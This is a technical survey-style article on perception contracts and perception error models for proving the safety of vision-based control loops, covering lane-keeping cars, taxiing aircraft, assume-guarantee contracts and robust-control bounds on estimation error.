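# Perception error models and perception contracts for closed-loop safety proofs

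## The control loop with a learned perception module

A vision-based control system steers a machine using a camera or similar sensor. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers relevant to the task, such as the distance to the middle of the lane, and a control program uses those numbers to compute the next command. Lane-keeping assistants in cars work roughly this way, and researchers have built simulated aircraft that taxi and land like this too.

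When a machine can kill people, engineers would like a proof that it is safe in every possible run, in addition to a good test record. The control program and the motion of the vehicle often allow such a proof, but the camera and the network mostly do not. A perception error model replaces the camera and network in the proof with a description of their possible mistakes. Perception contracts are one family of such descriptions. For each true situation, they list the estimates under which the machine stays safe.

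### A car that keeps its lane

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, analysed a simulated electric car on a straight road. Its true state consists of its position and its heading. The camera image goes, after some cropping and resizing, to LaneNet, a network that picks out the pixels belonging to lane markings. Curve fitting and a change of perspective turn those pixels into two numbers: the car's distance $d$ from the lane centre and the angle $\psi$ between car and lane. That pair is the estimate. A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, then sets the steering angle to

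$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $K$ a tuning constant, and cuts the result off at the largest angle the wheels allow. The car moves for a fraction of a second, the camera takes another image, and the cycle starts again. In one line:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, g(h(x(t), e(t)))\big)$$

In the formula, $x(t)$ is the true state at step $t$, and $e(t)$ is the environment, including light, weather, road surface, and the style of the lane markings. The perception module $h$ consists of the camera and the network, and its output $h(x(t), e(t))$ is the estimate of the state. The controller $g$ turns this estimate into a command, and the dynamics $f$ map the current state and the command to the next state. For the car, $f$ is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and uses trigonometry to compute where the car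 will be one time step later. Engineers have a formula for $f$ and a program for $g$, but nobody has $h$ in a comparable form, because $h$ includes how the camera forms an image of the scene.

Authors differ on how the environment $e(t)$ varies during a run. Hsieh and colleagues hold it fixed, whereas Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, let it take a fresh random value at every step. The choice matters because an error caused by the environment, such as low sun pulling the estimate to the left, may persist across frames if the environment is fixed but tends to cancel if it is redrawn at every step.

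### Invariants, reachable sets and model checking

Safety here means that the true state never enters an unsafe set. For the car, this set contains every state outside the lane boundaries. Later proofs use three tools to show safety.

An invariant is a set of safe states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. An analyst can prove that a set is invariant by examining a single step. If every state in the set, under every allowed environment, leads to a next state in the set, then a car that starts inside stays inside. Hsieh and colleagues built their invariant from the requirement that a tracking error, which combines distance and heading, must not grow from one step to the next.

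A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. The analyst starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains all their successors, and repeats this up to some time horizon. Exact sets can rarely be computed, so the tools enclose them in simple shapes such as boxes, which are somewhat too large. If the boxes stay clear of the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon, but a box that touches the unsafe set doesn't prove the system unsafe, because the box may just be too big. Sometimes a reachable set stops changing, which makes it an invariant. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) divided the states of a taxiing aircraft into 16,384 cells and found that after 16 seconds the reachable cells had shrunk to a fixed region near the centre of the runway.

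Model checking is an exhaustive algorithmic search through a model, here one with finitely many states, for violations of a property. When the transitions carry probabilities, the result is a number. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, write the taxiing question as

$$P_{=?}\,[\,F\,(|\mathit{cte}| > d)\,],$$

the probability that the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $\mathit{cte}$, eventually ($F$) exceeds a limit $d$. Programs such as PRISM and Storm compute this, provided that somebody has first cut the continuous positions into a finite number of cells.

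### Why direct verification fails

Each of these methods needs $h$, or at least a set guaranteed to contain every value $h$ can return. To get that set from the network itself, one would have to specify which images can occur in a given state. Katz and colleagues remark that, for the taxiing aircraft, this means defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

Tools for verifying networks usually consider all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, as a substitute for the images a camera can form. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, explain why this does not help with driving at night. A set large enough to contain the night-time version of a daytime image also contains images no camera can form, and a bound over the whole set has little to do with the effect of darkness.

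Geometric methods work better in special cases. Mitra and colleagues describe one that represents a scene as triangles and computes which camera positions yield identical images, though it took about an hour for scenes with 800 triangle edges. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes the images seen from a continuous range of camera positions in scenes made of up to 750,000 Gaussians, which are small, soft blobs of colour. Both methods need a model of the particular scene, which a car on an unfamiliar road does not have.

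Networks are also large. Mitra and colleagues speak of billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic perception networks. But parameter count is not always a good guide to how hard a network is to verify. The annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), but the task concerned only pixel changes to individual photographs, in some instances a change to one pixel. The competition's vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their proposers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

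Then there is the loop itself. A slightly wrong estimate gives a slightly wrong command, hence a different state and a different next image. Ghalan and colleagues calculate that a steering error $\Delta\delta$ that lasts $T$ seconds moves a car sideways by

$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta,$$

with $L$ the distance between the axles. The offset grows with the square of the time. Their simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side of its lane, and at 20 miles per hour an error of about 0.84 degrees uses that up in 1.85 seconds.

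A controller can correct many disturbances, but not a bias in the estimate it relies on. If LaneNet's distance estimate is always off by $b$ metres, the Stanley rule steers the car onto a path $b$ metres from the centre and keeps it there. A constant heading bias $c$ shifts the path by $(v/K)\tan c$. At 10 metres per second with $K = 1$ per second, a heading bias of two degrees shifts it by 35 centimetres.

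Feedback can also correct for errors, so a single wild estimate does little harm when the next ones are good. Ghalan and colleagues at first judged their networks by the worst single frame, which rejected networks that drove cleanly. A frame-by-frame proof can therefore be too strict about isolated errors while missing errors that accumulate.

Their work is also the best evidence that direct verification is possible in some cases. They trained steering networks of 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, small enough to analyse, and restricted the disturbance to blends between a clear image and the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, so that a single number between 0 and 1 sets its strength. For each network they computed how far the disturbance could bias the steering on average over the route, and compared this with a tolerance. On a simulated highway, every verification result agreed with the driving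 tests.

On a second road, a network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in low sun, even though the calculated bias at full disturbance strength was only 0.37 of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the bias peaking at 1.87 times the tolerance when the disturbance was at 60 per cent. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the laps took place at full strength. More probably, the calculation misses something about the loop, perhaps a bad stretch of road that the average hides, or the unfamiliar images that appear once the car has begun to drift. The tolerance itself also depends on a time constant that they fitted to laps on the highway. Their result is a useful prediction about small networks, but not yet a closed-loop proof.

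### Modelling the images or modelling the errors

One way to handle the missing $h$ is to train an image generator, a network that produces plausible images for a given true state, and to verify it together with the perception network. This includes the perception network in the proof, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The other way is to model only the errors in the estimate, without modeling the images. An error model works for a perception network of any size, but its accuracy is limited by the data used to build it.

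Katz and colleagues introduced the generator approach for closed loops with their taxiing aircraft, but sacrificed much realism. They reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replaced their first generator with a smaller one that the verification tool could handle, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). More recently, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reached a verdict on every part of the state space in a grey-image emergency-braking task, where the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent undecided. In the colour version they reached a verdict on over 80 per cent.

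Faithfulness to real images remains a problem. Most generators take random numbers as an extra input to vary the images of a given state, but these numbers have no physical meaning. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed them and obtained bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator yields only one image per state and so leaves out the changes in light and weather that made the problem hard. Their own generator takes physical conditions as its extra input, which at least makes clear which conditions a proof covers. Measurements are still needed to show whether real images under those conditions look like the generated ones.

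The error-model approach avoids this question by leaving images out of the model. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues write the estimate as the true value plus an error. The proof keeps the controller and the dynamics unchanged, and the analyst needs to bound only the error.

### The three parts of an error-model proof

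Proofs of this type follow a common plan:

1. Describe the errors: which estimates can occur in each true state, or how often each occurs.
2. Prove that the loop is safe when estimates that fit the description take the place of $h(x(t), e(t))$.
3. Show that the real perception module fits the description.

The argument is simplest when the description of the perception module is a set of allowed estimates. If the real estimates always lie in that set, every run of the real car is also a run of the simplified loop, so a proof about all runs of the simplified loop covers the car. Mitra and colleagues use "correctness" for the proof about the simplified loop and "conformance" for the requirement that the real estimates lie in the set. Peper and colleagues use the terms "abstraction", "verification" and "validation", where validation means a check against fresh data from the environment where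 the system will operate.

A description of the perception module must fit the module and also support a safety proof, and these requirements conflict. A description that allows any estimate fits every module but can't support a proof. Allowing only the real network's exact output also gives a perfect fit, but the analyst is left with the original problem of reasoning about the network itself. Useful descriptions fall between these extremes, and a perception contract is one whose sets of allowed estimates are chosen to keep the loop safe.

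Correctness is a mathematical question about $f$ and $g$, and control theory and computer science have decades of tools for answering it. Conformance has to be tested empirically, because it relates the network's estimate to a true position that is not among the network's inputs, so inspecting the weights cannot establish it. Testing requires images whose true state is known, from a simulator or from a vehicle with more accurate sensors. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts the difficulty to conformance. As statistical evidence in place of a proof, they report the share of test images whose estimates fall inside the allowed set. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because the test may not have the same mix of states and conditions as the road.

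The description itself can take several forms. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Form | Example for the lane-keeping car | Analysis of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed estimates | The reported distance is within 20 cm of the true one | Invariant or reachable set that covers every allowed estimate |
| Probability table | When the car is left of centre, the module reports "centre" in 3% of cases | Probabilistic model checking, which returns a chance of failure |
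| Sampled error process | Each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise | Many simulated runs, which return an estimated failure rate |

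## What a perception contract states and what it lets one prove

The theory behind sets of allowed estimates comes from contracts that engineers use for ordinary components, such as brakes and batteries.

### Contracts for ordinary components

A carmaker that buys brakes from one supplier and batteries from another wants to know, before the parts arrive, that they will work together. An assume-guarantee contract with each supplier lists what a part needs and what it then delivers. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define it as a pair $(A, G)$ of sets of behaviours, a behaviour being one possible history of all the quantities involved. The assumptions $A$ contain the histories in which the part gets what it needs, and the guarantees $G$ those in which it does its job. A part whose possible histories form the set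 $B$ satisfies the contract if

$$B \cap A \subseteq G.$$

Suppose a brake contract assumes at least 11 volts and guarantees a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. A brake that fails at 10 volts still satisfies it. We can therefore add every history outside $A$ to $G$ without changing which parts satisfy the contract, and the two operations below require this step.

A contract $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if $A \subseteq A'$ and $G' \subseteq G$, which means that a part meeting the new contract works under at least the same conditions and guarantees at least as much. For example, a brake that needs only 9 volts can replace the original without a new analysis of the car.

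Composition yields the contract for two parts together:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)},$$

where the bar means "everything outside". The barred term drops any assumption that the other part's guarantee already secures. If the battery guarantees 11 volts above −20 °C, the carmaker has to check the temperature but not the voltage.

Another operation, the quotient, takes a contract for the whole car and contracts for the parts that exist, and gives the least demanding contract that the missing part must satisfy. In a vision-based car, engineers already have the controller and the vehicle, and want to know what to require of the perception module.

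### Contracts for perception modules

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the term "perception contract". Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a compact definition. Let $R$ be a set of safe true states and $E'$ a range of environments. A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of estimates, subject to two conditions:

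$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E'$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ y \in M(x)$$

Astorga and colleagues include only correctness in the definition of a contract and treat conformance as a property that a given module may have or lack. Their usage is more convenient because engineers can then say that a module violates its contract.

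If both conditions hold, a car that starts in $R$ stays in $R$ for as long as the environment stays in $E'$. The proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose $x(t)$ is in $R$. By conformance, the estimate $y = h(x(t), e(t))$ lies in $M(x(t))$. By correctness, the next state $x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(y))$ lies in $R$. Since $x(0)$ is in $R$, every later state is also in $R$ and is therefore safe, because $R$ contains only safe states.

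The proof uses conformance only at states inside $R$, so there is no need to test the module on a car that has already left the lane. The proof holds whether the environment stays fixed or changes at every step, because the conditions cover every $e$ in $E'$. It also handles a consistent bias, such as low sun shifting the estimate in the same direction in every frame, the same way as random error, provided the biased estimates stay in $M(x)$.

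The estimates are reliable only while the car is in $R$, and the car stays in $R$ only while the estimates are reliable. This is not circular, because each estimate depends on the current state and affects the state only from the next step on. Contracts about entire runs would not be enough. Two such contracts are "if the state is always in $R$, the estimates are always allowed" and "if the estimates are always allowed, the state is always in $R$". A run with a disallowed estimate at step 5 and a lane departure at step 6 satisfies both, because both assumptions are false for that run.

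A toy example shows what such a contract looks like. Let $x$ be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, let the controller move the car back by half the estimated distance, so that $x(t+1) = x(t) - y/2$, and let $R$ be the states with $|x| \le 0.6$. The next state is in $R$ exactly when

$$2(x - 0.6) \le y \le 2(x + 0.6).$$

At the lane centre, any estimate between −1.2 and 1.2 is acceptable. At $x = 0.6$ the allowed range is 0 to 2.4, so the module may overstate the distance by 1.8 metres but understate it by only 0.6. A single symmetric error bound for all positions could be no larger than 0.6 metres. Astorga and colleagues similarly note that in real lane keeping, a car in the middle of the lane and parallel to it tolerates larger errors than a car at the edge.

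The car's true state $x$ is unknown at run time, so the car cannot look up $M(x)$. Miao and colleagues therefore use an inverse contract, which maps an estimate to the true states that could have produced it.

### The tightest and the loosest contract

For a given $R$, the smallest sets to which the module conforms contain exactly its possible outputs, and the largest correct sets contain every estimate that does no harm:

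$$M_{\min}(x) = \{h(x,e) : e \in E'\}, \qquad M_{\max}(x) = \{y : f(x,g(y)) \in R\}$$

The module meets some contract that proves $R$ invariant exactly when $M_{\min}(x) \subseteq M_{\max}(x)$ for every $x$ in $R$. This condition means that $f(x, g(h(x,e)))$ is in $R$ for every $x$ in $R$ and every $e$ in $E'$, so $R$ is an invariant of the real loop. In principle, then, replacing the module with a set loses nothing, because some contract proves that $R$ is an invariant whenever it is one.

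In practice nobody can compute $M_{\min}$, and Astorga and colleagues warn that the largest set may be too complicated to express in any reasonable logic. Analysts therefore look for a simple shape that lies between these two sets, usually with algorithms that learn it from labelled images.

If the contract allows only the module's exact output, one can run the network on recorded images and compute one step of the car's motion for each, but this tests the system only on those images.

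A contract that allows every output is correct only where no command can push the car out of $R$. For example, if the toy controller moves the car by at most 0.2 metres per step, every estimate is acceptable while the car is within 0.4 metres of the centre. The algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues handles this case by setting the radius of the allowed set to infinity where its solver proves that no estimate can break the invariant.

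A contract can also be impossible to meet, usually because the invariant is stricter than safety requires. Suppose the toy car must never move further from the centre. At $x = 0.01$ the estimate must then lie between 0 and 0.04 metres, and at the centre it must be exactly zero. Astorga and colleagues ran into this problem when they required a car to always move towards the centre line. Close to the line, even a very accurate network will sometimes place the car on the wrong side. They then applied the requirement only when the car was far enough from the centre, and found a contract that still kept it in its lane.

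### What the proof depends on

Conformance covers only the environments in $E'$, which someone has to specify. Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to name the factors that matter. For a vision-based landing system, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead start from a function that proves the system stable and look for the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which the proof holds.

Even within $E'$, the evidence for conformance comes from tests, which can put an upper bound on the rate of violations but can't rule them out. If 3,000 independent test images all conform, the true violation rate could still be about 0.1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At ten frames per second, that would be one violation every 100 seconds on average, but the induction needs conformance at every step. The proof no longer covers a run once a violation occurs, though the violation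 need not cause an accident, since the estimate may still lie in $M_{\max}(x)$, or the next state may be outside $R$ but still safe.

Checking estimates against a contract reveals more than counting lane departures. Astorga and colleagues explain that correctness holds for all the speeds and road surfaces in the vehicle model. An estimate that satisfies the contract during a slow drive on a dry road would therefore also have been good enough at a higher speed or on a wet road, though the camera might have produced a different estimate under those conditions.

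The safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues separately assumes that the vehicle model simulates reality, meaning that the model allows every behavior that the real vehicle and its surroundings can produce. The model can be crude; for instance, it can allow a certain amount of skidding without describing how wet the road is. If ice causes more skidding than the model allows, a car could leave its lane even with perfect perception.

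The controller's program may also differ from the formula for $g$. For example, programmers usually replace the arctangent in the steering rule with a function that handles a zero denominator. Hsieh and colleagues therefore inserted their contract into C code for the controller and the car and checked the result with CBMC, a verification tool for C programs.

### Contracts with probabilities

Strictly speaking, a module whose estimates are acceptable in 99.9 per cent of frames violates its contract. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, dealt with such cases by allowing statements of the form

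$$P\{\mu(v) \le 0\} \ge p$$

inside $A$ and $G$. With $\mu(v)$ as the size of the distance error minus 20 centimetres and $p = 0.99$, the statement means that the error is at most 20 centimetres with probability at least 99 per cent. A component still either satisfies the contract or does not. For linear systems with random disturbances, their algorithms turn the checks into optimisation problems that standard software can solve.

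Learned perception was part of the motivation for this work, but the main example is an aircraft's electrical power network. Nuzzo (2024) lists the 2019 journal version under a project on systems with AI-enabled components. Engineers can use the framework to state what a perception module must achieve, but not to check whether a given neural network achieves it.

The probabilities also apply to single steps. "At every step, the error is small with probability 0.99" is a much weaker statement than "with probability 0.99, the error is small at every step". If errors are independent across steps, a module that satisfies the weaker statement may get through 100 steps without a large error only 37 per cent of the time.

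*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches the probability to the whole run instead. The tool computes a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a run satisfies a contract, and a confidence $c$ that the bound is correct. The evidence can be a set of simulations, a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, or an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's guarantee. For two contracts with bounds $p_1$ and $p_2$ and confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, the combined bound is $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ and the combined confidence is $c_1 c_2$, provided the pieces of evidence are independent.

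Their main example is an emergency brake that must keep a simulated car more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

| Part | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance within 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption |
| Laser | Distance within 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow | Assumption |
| Camera | None | None |
| Filter | Reports the median of the three distances | Lean proof |
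| Controller | Brakes fully when the reported distance is too short | Lean proof |
| Brakes | Full braking reduces the speed by a fixed amount per step | Assumption, with probability at least 99% |

The median of three readings is within 0.1 metres of the truth if at least two of the readings are. In dry weather behind a wide car, the two readings that don't come from the camera are that accurate, so the perception contract holds regardless of the camera's reading. These conditions cover 35 per cent of cases, so the tool can run all its simulations on the other 65 per cent.

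With the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a lower bound of 94.59 per cent at 99.8 per cent confidence. Without them, eight hours gave a bound of 91.55 per cent, which was lower than the bound from fifteen minutes of simulation with them.

In the assurance case that Vin and colleagues print, the lower baseline figure comes from simulations that tested the perception contract in all conditions. The tool then combined the result with the same evidence about control and brakes. The paper describes this as testing the system as a whole, but a run counted as a failure if the distance estimate was ever off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car never came too close. A test of the whole car would have counted as failures only runs in which the gap shrank to 5 metres or less, and might well have given a higher bound.

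The reported counts also fit badly with the assumed sensor guarantees. Outside the guaranteed conditions, 197 of 3,643 valid runs failed. If no run fails inside them, about 3.6 per cent of all runs should fail. In the test over all conditions, 220 of 3,594 runs failed, or 6.1 per cent. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The simulated sensors may not meet the guarantees that the proof assumes, or a setting may have changed between the two tests. If the sensors are the cause, the figure of 94.59 per cent is unjustified even for the simulator.

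A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, offers a fairer comparison because its baseline tests the whole system. In eight hours, 1,752 simulated flights without a failure gave a bound of 99.61 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. With sensor and actuator guarantees for 53 per cent of the scenes, the bound rose to 99.81 per cent at the same confidence. The number of simulated flights was almost the same, 1,738. The improvement came from another 1,980 scenes that the tool counted as successes without simulating them, so it is valid only if the assumed guarantees hold.

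Neither example contains a neural network. The camera in the braking example reports the true distance plus a little random noise. Vin and colleagues also leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They do show that the method is becoming quicker to use. Writing the Lean proofs for the brake by hand took significant time, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

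### One contract for each situation

A single probability for all conditions can hide a condition in which the component is dangerously unreliable. If a detector works 99.9 per cent of the time in clear weather and 90 per cent in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 5 per cent of the time, the average is still 99.4 per cent. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operating conditions into situations and gives the component a separate contract in each. For example, two options each for rain, wind and time of day make eight situations.

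Each contract carries a degree of belief that the component does its job and a separate measure of uncertainty. With $r$ successes, $s$ failures and a constant $W$, usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. After 98 successes and two failures, the belief is 0.96 and the uncertainty is 0.02. Engineers can therefore distinguish situations where the component performs badly from those where they have hardly tested it. When it is unclear which situation the car is in, each observation counts fractionally towards several situations. An overall figure weights the situations by how often they are likely to occur.

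The formulas treat outcomes within a situation as independent trials with a constant failure rate. Successive video frames of the same pedestrian are not independent, so counting each frame as a trial would make the uncertainty shrink too fast. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of pedestrians and vehicles but left combining contracts across components to future work. They estimate how often the detector fails in each situation, and a closed-loop proof would still need a controller that tolerates those failures.

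### Perception assumptions in published guarantees

Papers that prove safety do not always state what they assume about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of physical systems run by software. It extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5 per cent of the assumption labels, while assumptions about models made up 53.8 per cent. Perception also accounted for a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees.

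The survey concludes that the link between reliable perception and safety often remains implicit. The percentages alone do not establish this, because papers about systems without cameras have no reason to mention perception, and some papers include perception errors in a larger model that the survey counts under modelling. The comparison between types of guarantee is stronger evidence, since perception errors matter at least as much for safety as for performance. As an example of good practice, the survey cites a safety proof for a system that sometimes loses measurements. The proof explicitly assumes that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing.

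## Worst-case bounds on state-estimation error in robust control

The simplest way to make an assumption about perception explicit is to put a number on it. In the additive bounded-error model, the estimate is the true value plus an error whose size never exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$y(t) = x(t) + e(t), \qquad |e(t)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The model assumes nothing else about the error, so a proof must cover even errors that an opponent picks at every step to cause a crash. In the corresponding perception contract, $M(x)$ is the interval from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$ in every state. Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance within given limits, has tools for handling such bounded errors.

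### How feedback amplifies errors

Take a system whose state grows by 10 per cent per step when left alone, and a controller that subtracts 0.6 times the estimate:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) - 0.6\,\big(x(t)+e(t)\big) = 0.5\,x(t) - 0.6\,e(t).$$

If $|e(t)| \le \varepsilon$, then $|x(t+1)| \le 0.5\,|x(t)| + 0.6\,\varepsilon$. The influence of the starting point halves at every step, and the errors contribute at most $0.6\,\varepsilon\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 1.2\,\varepsilon$ in total. The state therefore converges to the interval $[-1.2\,\varepsilon,\ 1.2\,\varepsilon]$, which is invariant. This bound is tight because a constant error of $-\varepsilon$ drives the state to $1.2\,\varepsilon$.

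The factor 1.2 is the gain $G$ of the loop: the largest long-run deviation that errors of size one can cause.

A constant error limit suits a learned module badly, since networks tend to do worse on images unlike their training data. Suppose the training data come from states near zero and the error limit grows with distance from there, $|e| \le \varepsilon + S|x|$. With a slope $S$ of 0.5, the inequality becomes $|x(t+1)| \le 0.8\,|x(t)| + 0.6\,\varepsilon$, and the radius rises to $3\,\varepsilon$. With a slope of 0.9, the coefficient of $|x(t)|$ is 1.04, so the argument gives no bound.

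The general condition follows from two inequalities. Let $X$ be the largest long-run deviation of the state and $E$ the largest long-run error. Then $X \le G E$ and $E \le \varepsilon + S X$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$X \le \frac{G\,\varepsilon}{1 - G S} \qquad \text{if } G S < 1.$$

Deviation causes error, which causes further deviation, so each pass around this loop must shrink the deviation. Control theorists call this requirement a small-gain condition. For $G = 1.2$, the slope must stay below 5/6.

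At a slope of 0.9, the system can actually fail. If the module understates every distance by 90 per cent, so that $e = -0.9x$, the state grows by 4 per cent per step. But if it overstates every distance by 90 per cent, the next state is $-0.04x$ and the system returns to zero almost at once. A bound on the size of the error does not distinguish between these two modules, which is one drawback of its simplicity.

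The gain also depends on the controller. Subtracting 1.1 times the estimate instead of 0.6 times lowers $G$ to 1.1, so a slope of 0.9 just passes, but the guaranteed radius is then $110\,\varepsilon$, which is probably too large to be useful.

### Keeping the system near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turned this reasoning into a design method for systems that see through a camera. They assume known, linear dynamics. A learned map turns each image into an estimate of part of the state, usually the position. In their main analysis the image depends only on the state, so the perception error is a fixed function $e(x)$. Around each training state $x_d$, out to a radius $r$, they assume that this function changes at a limited rate:

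$$\|e(x) - e(x_d)\| \le S\,\|x - x_d\|.$$

The guarantee needs three more quantities. $R_0$ is the largest error at any training state. $D$ is how far the system would stray from the training states if perception were perfect. $G$ is again the gain from perception error to state. The two inequalities of the scalar example become

$$\|x - x_d\| \le D + G\,\|e\|, \qquad \|e\| \le R_0 + S\,\|x - x_d\|,$$

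and together they give, for $SG < 1$,

$$\|x - x_d\| \le \frac{D + G R_0}{1 - S G}, \qquad \|e\| \le \frac{R_0 + S D}{1 - S G}.$$

(The published theorem has $D$ where the last formula has $SD$, apparently a slip, since the paper's own inequalities lead to $SD$.) The slope assumption holds only within the radius $r$, so the distance bound must not exceed $r$. Rearranged, that requirement reads

$$G \le \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

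Dean and colleagues impose the limit on $G$ as a constraint when they compute the controller. They use system level synthesis, which optimises the system's response to disturbances and errors directly, then derives the controller from that response. This makes the constraint convex, so standard solvers handle it well. The optimisation must balance low sensitivity to perception errors against accurate tracking, and fewer controllers satisfy the constraint when the task leads far from the training data.

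For one class of systems, Dean and colleagues prove that robust control's caution, often considered excessive, is necessary. If the controller's gain reaches $1/S$, some error function with slope $S$ destroys stability, so someone who knows only $S$ can't guarantee stability at that gain or above. A real network's error function may still be harmless, like that of the module that overstates distances.

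The experiments used synthetic images of a blurry white circle and dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both settings, the moving object had simple dynamics in which the command set its acceleration. The perception map for the circle was a linear function. For the driving images, it was either a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 points or a visual odometry system that matched each image against about 200 reference images. For all three maps, the error grew with distance from the training data roughly as assumed. The robust controllers kept the object near the training data, whereas standard controllers that ignored the growth of the error let it drift away until perception failed. The plots show medians and quartiles over 200 runs, so they give little information about the worst case, which the theorem concerns.

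### Safe plans for nonlinear systems

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extended the approach to nonlinear robots that must plan a path between obstacles. The network estimates only the parts of the state that one image can reveal, such as position and heading. An observer, a filter that combines these estimates with the equations of motion, estimates the rest, such as speed.

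The analysis rests on contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories converge towards each other at a known rate. Let $d_c$ be the distance between the robot and its plan, and $d_e$ the distance between the observer's estimate and the true state, both measured with suitable weights. In simplified form, the two distances obey

$$\dot d_c \le -\lambda_c\, d_c + L\, d_e + b_c, \qquad \dot d_e \le -\lambda_e\, d_e + b_e + c\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

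The controller shrinks $d_c$ at the rate $\lambda_c$, and the observer shrinks $d_e$ at the rate $\lambda_e$. The constant $L$ measures how much a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, $b_c$ and $b_e$ account for disturbances and image noise, and $c\,\bar\varepsilon$ accounts for the network's error, which is bounded by $\bar\varepsilon$. Integrating the inequalities gives a reachable set for each moment, and together these sets form a tube around the plan.

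If the error limit grows as the robot strays from its plan, the second inequality gains a term $m\,d_c$. The bounds then stay finite for all time only if $L m < \lambda_c \lambda_e$, which is the small-gain condition again. Since a plan has a finite duration, the planner can also use a growing tube, provided the tube avoids the obstacles until the robot arrives.

Chou and colleagues offer three choices for $\bar\varepsilon$:

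| Error limit | Works well when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for the whole region covered by training data | The error is similar everywhere | A single spike raises the limit everywhere |
| Error at a training point plus a constant times the distance from it | The tube is narrow | The limit grows with the width of the tube |
| Largest training error inside the tube plus a fixed margin for gaps in the data | The tube is wide | Sparse data make the margin large |

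The planner builds a path piece by piece. It accepts a piece only if the tube avoids all obstacles and stays inside a trusted domain, where training data exist and the controller and observer are known to work.

In simulation, a car with a depth camera followed 150 such plans and never left its tube. The car left its tracking tube in 90 of 150 trials when the planner used the same tubes but ignored the trusted domain, and in 60 when the planner assumed perfect estimates. For a simulated quadrotor, the corresponding counts were 0, 61 and 142 out of 150.

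In another simulation, a robot arm held a rubber duck in front of a camera and had to determine the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians. With the full method, it succeeded in all 100 trials. It succeeded in only 7 when it held still, because it could not move the duck to where the network is more accurate.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

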